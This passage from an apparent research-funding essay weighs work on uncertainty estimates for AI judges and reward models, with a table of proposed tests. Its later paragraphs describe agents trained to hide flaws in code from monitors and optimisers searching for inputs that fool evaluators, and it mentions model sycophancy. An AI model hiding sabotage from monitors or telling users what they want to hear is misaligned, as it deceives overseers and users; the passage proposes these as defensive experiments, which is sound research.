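Neglect is an argument for funding because the first few researchers on a problem can usually take the easiest and most valuable projects. A common simplification is that each doubling of the number of researchers produces the same amount of progress. An extra researcher's contribution is then proportional to the importance of the problem divided by the number of people already working on it. If 20 people work on uncertain evaluators and 200 on another topic, the other topic has to be ten times as important for an extra researcher to contribute as much there.

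Both inputs to that calculation are doubtful here. Judging by the lists of research priorities, few alignment researchers seem to work on evaluators' uncertainty, but nobody has counted them. The wider field of uncertainty estimation is crowded. The co-author writes in the post that the main symposium on approximate Bayesian inference attracted fewer junior researchers over the years. This could mean the field is short of people, or that young researchers had noticed the methods didn't yet work.

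Comparing the importance of different safety problems is even harder. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to choose problems that will persist or get worse as models grow. By that standard, calibration is a reasonable choice, but sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, looks more urgent. Scores on the sycophancy benchmark had a correlation of −66.8% with capability, so more capable models tended to do worse, while calibration error was only weakly related to accuracy. These correlations don't measure how much harm either problem causes or how much a grant would reduce it.

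The IAPS ranking is also based on opinions, and only four specialists gave them. The claim that other agendas produce more per researcher may well be true, but it is a judgement, as is the claim that this one is good value for money.

### What a funder could test

A funder doesn't have to settle every argument before spending anything, because fairly small projects could test most of them:

| Argument | Applies to | Present support | Possible test |
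|---|---|---|---|
| Safety verdicts need uncertainty estimates | Evaluators | Evidence that judges err; judgement that estimates would help | Send uncertain verdicts to people and compare with random referral |
| Few people work on the problem | Reward models and evaluators | Research lists and personal accounts | Sort recent papers and grants by what they estimate |
| Calibration is separate from capability | Model confidence | Correlations across models | Repeat the measurements on new models, reward models and judges |
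| Developers will reduce confident errors themselves | Model confidence | Benchmark gains; motives inferred | Ask companies for calibration figures on products and internal judges |
| Deceptive systems may be certain | Model confidence and, in part, evaluators | Judgement | Plant sabotage and give monitors a fixed amount of human review |
| Estimates fail on unfamiliar inputs and under search | Reward models and evaluators | Experiments on small systems | Search for answers that fool both the score and the estimate |
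| The usual measures miss uncertainty about values | Mainly reward models | Conceptual argument | Train reward models on several kinds of human judgement |
| Other agendas return more | All uses | Judgement | No direct test |

The referral test is probably the best value, because it addresses the argument that matters most for safety. Suppose a judge is wrong about 20% of cases, and people have time to review 20% of its verdicts and correct the errors. Choosing those cases at random would leave 16% of all verdicts wrong. Choosing them with an uncertainty estimate would leave 10% wrong if half of the errors were among them. About 600 cases with trustworthy labels would be enough to detect that difference. If each case took an expert half an hour at $150 an hour, the labels would cost $45,000. Long agent logs, at three hours each, would cost $270,000 to label, a small part of the hypothetical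 $10 million in the IAPS survey of specialists.

The cases should include writing styles, attacks and subjects that the judge's developers didn't use, because the audits found problems there. Researchers should also test using the reviewers' hours to label new data for retraining the judge. If referring cases by uncertainty worked better than referring them at random, but retraining worked better than both, the funder should pay for labels instead.

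Steiner's own list of wanted experiments includes the search test, which would measure how easily an optimiser can find inputs that fool both an uncertainty estimate and the original score, and whether those inputs look natural to people. Researchers could count how many attempts an optimiser needs to fool each method. Raising that number from 1,000 to 2,000 would be of little use in training, but raising it to a million would answer much of the objection.

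For the deception test, one team could train agents to hide flaws in code while another ran two monitors. Both monitors would get the same hours of human review, but only one would use uncertainty to choose what people read. The agents should then be allowed to adapt, because a monitor that catches only their first attempts would confirm the worry about camouflage.

Testing Steiner's objection about values would depend more on human participants than on computing power. Researchers could collect people's quick reactions, considered judgements and later regrets about the same answers, then train a group of reward models on each. If disagreement between the groups of models predicted where people changed their minds about new answers, and disagreement within a group didn't, that would support his view that the usual measures leave out something important. It would also give funders a reason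 to pay for new ways of asking people what they value before paying for larger ensembles.
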